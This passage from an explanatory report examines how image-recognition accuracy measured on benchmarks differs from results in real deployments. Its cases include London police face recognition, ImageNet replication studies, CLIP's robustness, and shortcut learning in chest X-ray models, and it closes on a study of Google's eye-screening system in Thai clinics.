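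NIST has also tested face recognition on poorer pictures than mugshots. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reported that the error rate of live recognition can rise by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* traced this figure to NIST results from 2020, which compared mugshots with photographs taken "in the wild". The figure therefore came from a laboratory test on harder pictures, not from measurements in the street.

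The objection about size applies strongly to searches of the internet or a national photo archive, but only weakly to a London watchlist of 18,000, which is far smaller than NIST's files. The objection about picture quality is the strongest of the three for retrospective searches. It is weaker where police can control the conditions, as the record of live recognition in London shows.

### Eight of 42 and 2,067 of 2,077

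The first independent evidence from London's streets showed poor accuracy. In 2019, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex reviewed trials by the Metropolitan Police, the capital's main force, and found that only eight of 42 matches could be confirmed as correct. Canmetin and colleagues cite this result against the benchmark scores. Some of the other 34 matches may also have been correct, because officers dismissed 16 on sight as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the remaining 22 people, and identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person. Even among the people officers checked, the software was right in only eight of 22 cases.

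South West Londoner calculates from deployment records that the share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure must rest on very few alerts, since so few deployments took place that year, but the share clearly fell. According to POST, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, and they led to 962 arrests. The force's record, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists about 2,400 alerts up to early September, of which 13 were confirmed as false.

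Two error rates are cited, and they differ more than a thousandfold because they have different denominators. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, which is 0.5% of alerts. The false positive rate, which POST gives, is 0.0003%, or ten out of more than 3 million faces scanned. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* adds that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. This fits the pattern in both laboratory tests, but the deployment record does not give the ethnicity of the people scanned, so nobody can calculate a rate for each group.

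Several things changed between the trials and 2025, including the software and the threshold, so we cannot credit the improvement to any one of them. The conditions also favour the system. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* reports that the watchlist consists mainly of custody pictures, because images from security cameras are not accurate enough. Police also choose where the camera stands and how many people pass it. The civil liberties group Statewatch, in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, expects objections based on inaccuracy to become less convincing as such figures improve, and would rather debate whether police should scan crowds at all.

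The London figures are evidence that few alerts are wrong, but they do not show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. The 2026 record has columns for true and false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for people missed. When the camera misses someone, there is no alert, so the police do not know who it was.

If the system finds 89% of the wanted people who pass, the 2,067 true alerts mean it missed about 255. If it finds only 60%, it missed about 1,380. The number of alerts and the share that were right would be the same in both cases. A force could improve its published record by raising the threshold, since it would have fewer false alerts and nobody would see the extra misses. Sending volunteers past the camera, as in the 2022 deployments, is the only method described here that can measure both kinds of error, and it would cost little to repeat in winter.

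### The ACLU, Amazon and the default setting

An American dispute had already shown how much an accuracy claim can depend on the threshold. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, or 5%, with photographs of other people. Nearly 40% of the wrongly matched members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

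The ACLU had left the threshold at the default similarity of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work and that 80% was meant for less serious uses. It reported finding no false matches when it searched for members of Congress among about 850,000 faces with the threshold at 99%.

Amazon was right that the ACLU had not tested the software at the recommended setting. But the ACLU argued that a police department buying the software would get the same default, and nothing in the product would stop the department from using it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer that Amazon had presented as a success, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not use a threshold. Its officers looked through the few best matches instead.

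The default threshold of 80% is less strict than it sounds. The ACLU's search made more than 13 million comparisons and produced 28 false matches, or about one in 480,000. But each member of Congress was compared with 25,000 people, so one member in 19 was wrongly matched. At a threshold of 99%, the software would also miss more people who really were on file, and Amazon's result of no false matches does not show how many.

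The fairest threshold for judging a product is the one its customers will use. A supplier that recommends 99% can make that the default for police customers, and it would then be reasonable to expect testers to use it. Until then, a test at the default setting measures results that police could get.

### How British police chose their thresholds

For live recognition, the laboratory recommended a threshold of 0.64 in the NEC software that London uses, and British forces have mostly followed this advice. Biometric Update quotes the Metropolitan Police as saying that they used a minimum of 0.6 before changing to 0.64 in July 2024. POST gives a threshold of 0.6 for the 2,077 alerts, but that figure seems to be out of date, because the force counted those alerts from September 2024 onwards. South Wales Police also use 0.64 and require a written reason for going lower.

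Essex Police set the threshold on their Corsight system to 55 in August 2024. This number cannot be compared with 0.64 because each algorithm has its own scale. By the force's own assessment, the system made one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. That rate is far lower than the laboratory's estimate for the same threshold, perhaps because of a shorter watchlist or a different mix of passers-by. The force still paused its deployments after it identified possible risks to accuracy and fairness, according to the data protection regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026).

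Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec algorithm used for retrospective searches was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, from documents they obtained. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the match threshold to a level at which most of the bias disappeared, but reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey say the reversal came a month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which draws on the police inspectorate's report, places both the announcement and the reversal in November 2024.

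The higher threshold cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. On the laboratory's sharp pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the true positive rate by only seven percentage points. If the police's pictures had been as sharp and most of their matches right, a similar change could not have removed three quarters of those matches. Many of the lost matches were probably wrong, and real matches from poor pictures probably tended to score below the new threshold, but the two percentages alone cannot show which mattered more. The forces treated the fall as a loss of leads, although a possible match that nobody has checked may be the wrong person.

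The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. It may have been 0.80 or below, since the Home Office cited a figure of "over 99%" and the software reached 99% in the laboratory's test only at those thresholds. At those thresholds, the false positive rate for Black women was 9.9% or higher.

The Home Office defends a low threshold by pointing out that a match is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews the match, and both are supposed to look for other evidence before anyone acts. If these checks work, a low threshold takes some staff time but lets police find criminals whom they would miss with a higher one. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its false positive rates don't measure how often police wrongly suspect someone.

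In November 2025 the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to review how forces use retrospective searches, and it published its findings in 2026. Its announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, described retrospective search as a valuable tool when used appropriately, but reported that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. Biometric Update adds that about a third of officers wrongly thought that a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, citing the Guardian, reports that some officers had also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces.

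The inspectors could not establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces now make more than 300,000 searches a year, but they could not clearly show that the searches had improved their results, because many did not keep the necessary records. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including national rules by the end of 2027 on what forces must record.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia and says it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The inspectorate wants the new national system in place by December 2027.

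## How far accuracy falls on new pictures

British police have a laboratory result for sharp portraits but none for security camera stills. Most people who rely on a benchmark score also have no test of the system on their own pictures. Researchers have therefore measured how much accuracy falls on new pictures and looked for patterns that might predict the fall.

### What can change

A distribution shift can take several forms, shown here with cows and camels:

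- changed appearance: fog rolls in or someone hangs the camera higher, so the pictures look different, although the right label for each picture follows the same rule as before;
- changed class frequencies: the benchmark has as many cows as camels, while a desert reserve has nine camels for every cow;
- changed mix of subgroups: 5% of the benchmark's cows stand on sand, compared with half of the cows on a coastal farm.

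If accuracy within each class stays the same, it is easy to calculate how new class frequencies change overall accuracy. A classifier that recognises 98% of cows and 80% of camels is right on 89% of the benchmark and about 82% of the reserve's pictures. The same calculation works for subgroups. If the classifier recognises 99% of cows on grass and 60% of cows on sand, it finds 97% of the benchmark's cows and about 80% of those on the coastal farm.

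This calculation is impossible for fog because the benchmark has no foggy pictures. Real shifts also tend to combine these changes. A coastal farm, for example, has different light as well as more sand.

### A second test set for ImageNet

A new test set made by the same method as the original is the mildest shift. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made one for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They collected candidate pictures from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers looked at grids of 48 candidates for a class and selected those that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

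The grids also contained some of ImageNet's own validation pictures, so the researchers knew how often workers selected them. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures.

Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points:

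| Model | Original pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The ranking hardly changed. The paper lists eight of the more than 60 models, and none of those eight moved more than three places. The old benchmark therefore ranked the models well but overstated how often they would be right on new pictures.

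Chance cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most about one point. Another suspect was the long reuse of the test pictures. If that had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost slightly less. The new accuracies closely follow the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

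so each point gained on the old pictures came with about 1.1 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where an old method fell from 85.6% to 73.1% and the best network only from 98.4% to 95.5%. They could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

That left the pictures themselves. The researchers drew two more test sets from the same candidates, with stricter rules about how many workers had to select a picture:

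| New test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% for every picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing only how strictly the pictures were selected moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. But strictness did not seem to explain the drop on the matched set. ImageNet's own pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%, so by that measure the new ones should have been no harder.

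### How noisy votes made the new pictures harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and the errors do not cancel out if the two groups of pictures differed before matching.

Suppose that workers select a clear picture with a probability of 0.9 and an unclear one with a probability of 0.6. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their pictures, so 800 in 1,000 are clear. Among raw candidates from Flickr, only 300 in 1,000 are. Now take the pictures that exactly eight of ten workers selected. A clear picture gets this result 19.4% of the time and an unclear one 12.1% of the time:

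| | Clear, with eight votes | Unclear, with eight votes | Share that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures | 155 | 24 | 87% |
| 1,000 Flickr candidates | 58 | 85 | 41% |

These pictures all have the same number of votes, but most of the Flickr ones are unclear pictures that got that many by chance. A network that is right on 85% of clear pictures and 55% of unclear ones would score 81% on the ImageNet group and 67% on the Flickr group, so the matching alone would produce a 14-point gap.

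Collecting more votes per picture reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, the new test set is a mix of the kind of pictures the researchers wanted and the candidate pool they drew from. With n votes per picture, the wanted share is n/(n + α + β), where α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread among the candidates. If α and β are both 2, the wanted share is 71% with ten votes and 91% with 40.

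The flaw does not show in the average of the votes used for matching, because that average includes the votes that favored some pictures by chance. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was now clearly lower for the new pictures, at 80.7%, than for ImageNet's, at 85.2%. Both averages were higher than before, perhaps because the team paid workers more and admitted only those with a good record.

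Engstrom and colleagues then reweighted the new pictures to match the originals on these better votes, and the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained because even forty votes per picture are noisy. A standard correction for it brought the drop to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the voting brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The flaw also appears in Recht and colleagues' own votes. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of those votes per picture, the drop grew from 12 points to 14. They also tried leaving some of the original votes out of the matching. The chosen pictures' average selection frequency was two to three points lower on those votes than on the ones used for matching.

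About 70% of the drop comes from pictures that were less clear than intended. The correction also changed the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (±0.09). Later models now appear to lose about as much accuracy as earlier ones, so there is still no sign that reusing the test set distorted the comparison between them.

The reply is only partly reassuring for someone using a network, because the less clear pictures are correctly labeled and the networks' errors on them are real. A user whose pictures are slightly less clear than ImageNet's should expect a similar drop in accuracy.

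### Accuracy on the line

The straight-line pattern in the ImageNet replication turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on ordinary test pictures on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted pictures on the vertical axis. Nearly all the points lay below the diagonal, which marks equal accuracy on both, and they often fell close to a single line.

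A straight line closely fits the relationship between models' accuracy on the original test pictures and their accuracy on new ones. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years, scored on the region of the world where each model did worst. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more pictures from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, lay on the same line as modern networks.

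Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that produces such lines. Give each network a skill s and each picture a difficulty, and let difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends on skill minus difficulty through the normal curve Φ, the accuracy is

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

With σ² = 3 and μ = 0, networks with skills of 2 and 3 score 84.1% and 93.3%. On pictures that are harder by 0.8 on average, they score 72.6% and 86.4%. The same increase in difficulty lowers the weaker network's score by 11.5 points and the stronger one's by 6.9. We should therefore expect better networks to show a smaller drop even if nobody had found a way to make them more robust. Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on a stretched scale, Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy, on which this model gives an exactly straight line.

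The rule has some important exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals and tested them on slides from another hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. For wildlife cameras, the R² between scores at familiar and new sites was 0.88 for networks pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 for those trained from scratch.

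Random noise also weakened the linear relation between accuracy on ordinary and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, giving an R² of 0.44. With noise that had the same statistical pattern as the pictures themselves, R² rose to 0.93. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can also reverse. When the training data has wrong labels and many irrelevant features, models that do better on ordinary test pictures can do worse on shifted ones, and shortcuts can contribute to this.

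### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on shifted pictures may reflect general ability and nothing more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher score on shifted pictures but lost almost three times as much. To separate the two effects, they define effective robustness as

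ρ = accuracy on shifted pictures − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the accuracy that the line gives for an ordinary model with the same ordinary accuracy.

Take ResNet-152 on ImageNetV2. Its point lies at 78.3 across and 67.0 up, which is 11.3 points below the diagonal. At 78.3 the line has a height of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7. The effective robustness of ResNet-152 is therefore 67.0 − 66.7 = 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of about 0.9. It loses as much as any network of its ability. (Taori and colleagues fit their line on a stretched scale too, which makes little difference here.)

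"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 built or trained specifically to be robust. On natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs from other sources, these methods rarely gave a model effective robustness, which is accuracy above what its ImageNet score predicts. Training on much more data sometimes did, but not by much. The best of the models trained this way scored 2.1 percentage points above the prediction on ImageNetV2, and one trained on 300 million pictures scored 0.2 points below it. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so the networks' drop in accuracy was not inevitable.

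A network with high effective robustness can still be a worse choice than an ordinary one. Some networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an effective robustness of 6.7 points on average on a test that required the right answer on every one of several nearly identical video frames. But the training also made them less accurate in general, and those built on ResNet-50 scored 8.5 points lower on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50.

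### Artificial damage

Collecting new photographs is slow, so many researchers damage old ones instead. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard collection, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. The damage includes several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as coarse pixels and heavy JPEG compression. Models tested on ImageNet-C must not be trained on these kinds of damage.

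Some kinds of damage cause more errors than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every network with AlexNet. For each kind of damage, they add up a network's error rates at the five levels and divide by AlexNet's total to get the corruption error. If a network's error rates are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the network's corruption error is 250/400, or 62.5%. Results are usually summarized as the average over all 15 kinds.

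On damaged pictures, ResNet-50's error rate averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. Its lead was considerably larger on undamaged pictures, where it made only 55% as many errors (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much damage raised each network's error rate above its own level on undamaged pictures, and found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet by that measure.

A model's robustness to artificial damage is a poor predictor of its robustness on new photographs. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness on damaged pictures and on ImageNetV2, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. A supplier who advertises good results on ImageNet-C has shown that a model copes with noise and blur, which is useful for a camera in the rain, but has shown little about how it will perform in a different country or with different customers.

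### Whether web-scale training closed the gap

CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures, was the first model to score far above the line. OpenAI tested it zero-shot, meaning without any training on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compares it with ImageNet networks on seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, sketches, artworks, video frames and the household objects of ObjectNet. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted pictures by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that zero-shot CLIP models score well above the line, averaged over five shifts.

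Much of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI adapted CLIP to ImageNet by keeping its features and training only the last step on ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the shifted pictures fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on artworks and other renditions and 3.8 on ObjectNet. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose clearly only on ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet. OpenAI did not claim to know why the gain failed to carry over to most of the sets, but the last step may have come to rely on cues that hold only in ImageNet. An organisation that adapts a robust model to its own small collection should test it again afterwards.

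CLIP learned from captions instead of fixed labels, and from a far larger and more varied set of pictures than earlier networks, so the result did not show which difference mattered. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang et al., 2022) separated the two by comparing models trained on ImageNet pictures with their original captions, using CLIP's method, with models trained on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

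Captions alone are therefore not enough, so the pictures are the most likely cause. The experiment does not prove that their variety is what matters, and captions might still help in a much larger collection. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) argues that captions do help.

CLIP's result may come from training on pictures like those in the tests, but copies of the test pictures don't explain it. OpenAI searched CLIP's training data for near-duplicates of the test pictures. Across 35 datasets, the typical overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures became public only after OpenAI had collected the training data.

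A model may, however, have trained on sketches similar to those in a test without having seen exact copies. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023 and 2024), who found that test sets with unusual styles, such as drawings, overlap in style with LAION-400M, a public web collection of the kind used to train models like CLIP. The pictures in these test sets were new to a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but their style is not new to a model trained on the web. This finding does not settle how much of CLIP's advantage depends on the overlap.

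Training on pictures from the web helped CLIP little with handwritten digits. It recognised 88% of the digits in MNIST, an old and easy benchmark, and did worse than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. OpenAI found almost no similar pictures in the training data. This suggests that web-scale training closed much of the gap by making fewer pictures unfamiliar. That helps most users, whose pictures resemble something on the web, but it is less help to someone with an unusual sensor or a medical scanner.

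### Models and people on LAION-C

ImageNet-C has the same weakness as the drawings, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C using six distortions that should be rare anywhere. They rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, redrew them as short vertical lines, shifted strips and colours sideways, covered them with geometric shapes, covered them with small stickers, or made alternate squares much lighter and darker. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the web pictures and ImageNet-C about 40.

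Each distortion has five levels. The task was to sort pictures into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people took the same test in a darkened laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and two more to click on an answer, and earned a bonus for doing well. The table gives accuracy in percent over all five levels:

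| Distortion | ResNet-50 | Best model | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 53.6 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 18.8 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Shifted strips | 20.8 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Light and dark squares | 23.4 | 98.6 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| All six | 19.9 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 55.2 |

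The best model beat the best person by 12 points overall on this test, although people had been far ahead on similar tests a few years earlier. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person and just below the best person.

The models still lost a great deal of accuracy. One large network that was right on 99.8% of the undistorted pictures averaged 57.3% on the distorted ones. After training on pictures with the same distortions, it improved from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so the distorted pictures did contain the information it needed.

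The models' lead over people is largest on three distortions that people find very hard, but it may not come from better object recognition. At the strongest level, stickers and shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models then identify a boat, for instance, from the background still visible. A model using that shortcut would fail on a boat in a car park. The leading networks had also trained on ImageNet, the source of the test photographs, while the people had only a ten-minute warm-up. The best person was still slightly ahead on mosaics and shifted strips, where an observer has to put the whole picture together.

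### Predicting the drop before deployment

If other models have already been tested on the new pictures, the line gives a good estimate of a new model's accuracy on them from its benchmark accuracy. But someone has to label the new pictures before the line can be drawn.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to estimate accuracy on new pictures without labels, using how often two models give the same answer. Where models' accuracies on new pictures lie on a line when plotted against their accuracies on ordinary ones, the agreement between pairs of models tends to lie on nearly the same line. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of ordinary pictures and 80% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 68%. The line through these points is 1.2 × ordinary agreement − 28, so a model with an ordinary accuracy of 85% should score about 74% on the new pictures. The method cannot be trusted for cases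 like the tissue slides, where accuracies don't lie on a line.

Models can also agree because the same cue misleads them all. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, start from the cues instead. They tested vision-language models on questions such as "is there a fork?", where a laid table suggests yes even if the fork is missing. Their method ranks models for a new set of pictures without running any of them on it. The predicted error is

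error on ordinary questions + reliance × shift,

with one such product for each cue if there are several. Reliance is the extra error that a misleading cue causes. To measure it, Mohammad and Younis took 100 labelled pictures, digitally erased an object but left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. From the resulting error rate they subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same pictures. Shift is the share of questions in the new set on which the cue misleads. A separate program estimates it, after 650 to 1,200 labelled examples have shown how often that program is wrong.

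Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 5% and a reliance of 0.5, and model B has an ordinary error of 8% and a reliance of 0.1. If the cue misleads on 2% of questions, the predicted errors are 6% for A and 8.2% for B. If it misleads on 80%, they are 45% for A and 16% for B. B becomes the better choice once the cue misleads on more than 7.5% of questions, so no single leaderboard could rank them correctly for every user.

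Mohammad and Younis registered their predictions and then tested the method on new photographs from three collections, with sets of questions in which 80% were misleading. The table gives the error rate of the chosen model:

| How the model was chosen | COCO | OpenImages | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.7% | 28.3% | 25.4% |
| Lowest error on ordinary questions | 6.6% | 31.5% | 29.3% |
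| Reliance and shift | 6.4% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Lowest error on 400 labelled questions from the new set | 5.3% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

On OpenImages and Objects365, choosing the model with the best ordinary score was worse than choosing at random. The new method cut the error by more than a third. On COCO, contrary to the prediction, the new method made no clear difference, because nearly all the models answered the misleading questions correctly.

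These sets contain far more misleading questions than most users would meet. On questions about random objects, about 2% of which are misleading, choosing a model by this method worked no better than choosing by ordinary error among 21 models, and worse among 30. The method covers only yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and someone has to know or guess which cues matter. It also does not reliably predict the size of the drop. On COCO, the predicted error was several times too high.

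The last row of the table suggests a simpler approach for anyone who can get pictures from the place where the model will be used. Labelling 400 of them led to a choice at least as good as the new method's. The same 400 pictures also give a usable estimate of the accuracy to expect. If a model is right on 80% of them, the standard error is two percentage points.

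## Results from hospitals, wildlife cameras, police video and roads

Even 400 labelled pictures from the right place don't show how results depend on who takes the pictures and how people act on the software's answers. A field test covers both, but much of the best-known evidence comes from running a finished system on stored pictures from somewhere else.

### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

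Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC was 0.931 on other patients from those two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, none of which were used in training.

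The deceptive cue was which hospital an X-ray came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its pneumonia label also covered cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

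Suppose a system ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other cases came from NIH. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without, the system ranks them correctly 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUROC is therefore about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

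The 0.931 was misleadingly high because the network could use differences between the hospitals to raise its score on the pooled test. When the same network was scored on one hospital at a time, which removed that advantage, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so it did as well in Indiana, at 0.815, as at either of them. With a threshold that caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the false positive rate was 29% on the pooled test but 77% both in Indiana and at NIH alone.

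To check the explanation, the researchers built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on X-rays from the familiar hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09 either way, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

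The problem persists even when a network is trained and tested at a single hospital. One network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

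A test at another hospital would not catch every shortcut either. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues point out that this shortcut would work in any hospital, except on patients who have just arrived and don't have a tube yet.

### COVID-19 detectors and stricter labels

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme version of the same situation. Researchers in a hurry often combined X-rays of infected patients from new collections with X-rays of everyone else from older ones. When all positive cases come from one source and all negative cases from another, a rule based only on the source has an AUROC of 1.

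DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained COVID-19 detectors in the usual way, on collections of this kind. The networks were nearly perfect on held-out X-rays from the same collections but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers found that the networks relied on text markers at the edge of the picture and the position of the patient's shoulders, along with some regions inside the lungs. As in the pneumonia study, nobody was treated on the basis of these results.

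The way images are labelled can also make a public dataset easier than clinical practice. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* compares two collections of children's X-rays, a public one from Guangzhou and one from a hospital in Hainan, where doctors based each diagnosis on pathogen tests and symptoms as well as the X-ray. The average F1 of standard networks was up to 0.19 lower on the Hainan set, and one network's F1 for viral pneumonia was 0.32 lower. The paper calls the good results on public data spurious. Some of the difference may arise because an X-ray often can't show whether a virus or a bacterium caused the illness.

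### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

In tests, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina caught more than 90% of cases and cleared more than 90% of healthy eyes. Beede and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%, as too poor to grade.

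The main cause was that many clinics had no room they could darken. A good photograph of the retina requires a wide pupil, and the pupil widens in the dark. Slow internet connections added to the delays because the clinics had to upload each photograph to a server.

Rejecting a photograph is safer than giving a wrong answer, but the nurse then had to try again or refer the patient to a specialist, who might be far away. Rejections annoyed nurses when they could see nothing wrong with the eye themselves. An accuracy figure based only on gradable photographs doesn't count these rejections. If a system catches 90% of cases in the photographs it accepts, and it rejects 21% of sick patients' photographs, it flags only 0.79 × 0.90 = 71% of the sick patients. Whether the clinic finds the others depends on the referrals.

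No deceptive cue was involved here, and a better network might have helped less than a set of blinds.

### Wildlife cameras at new sites

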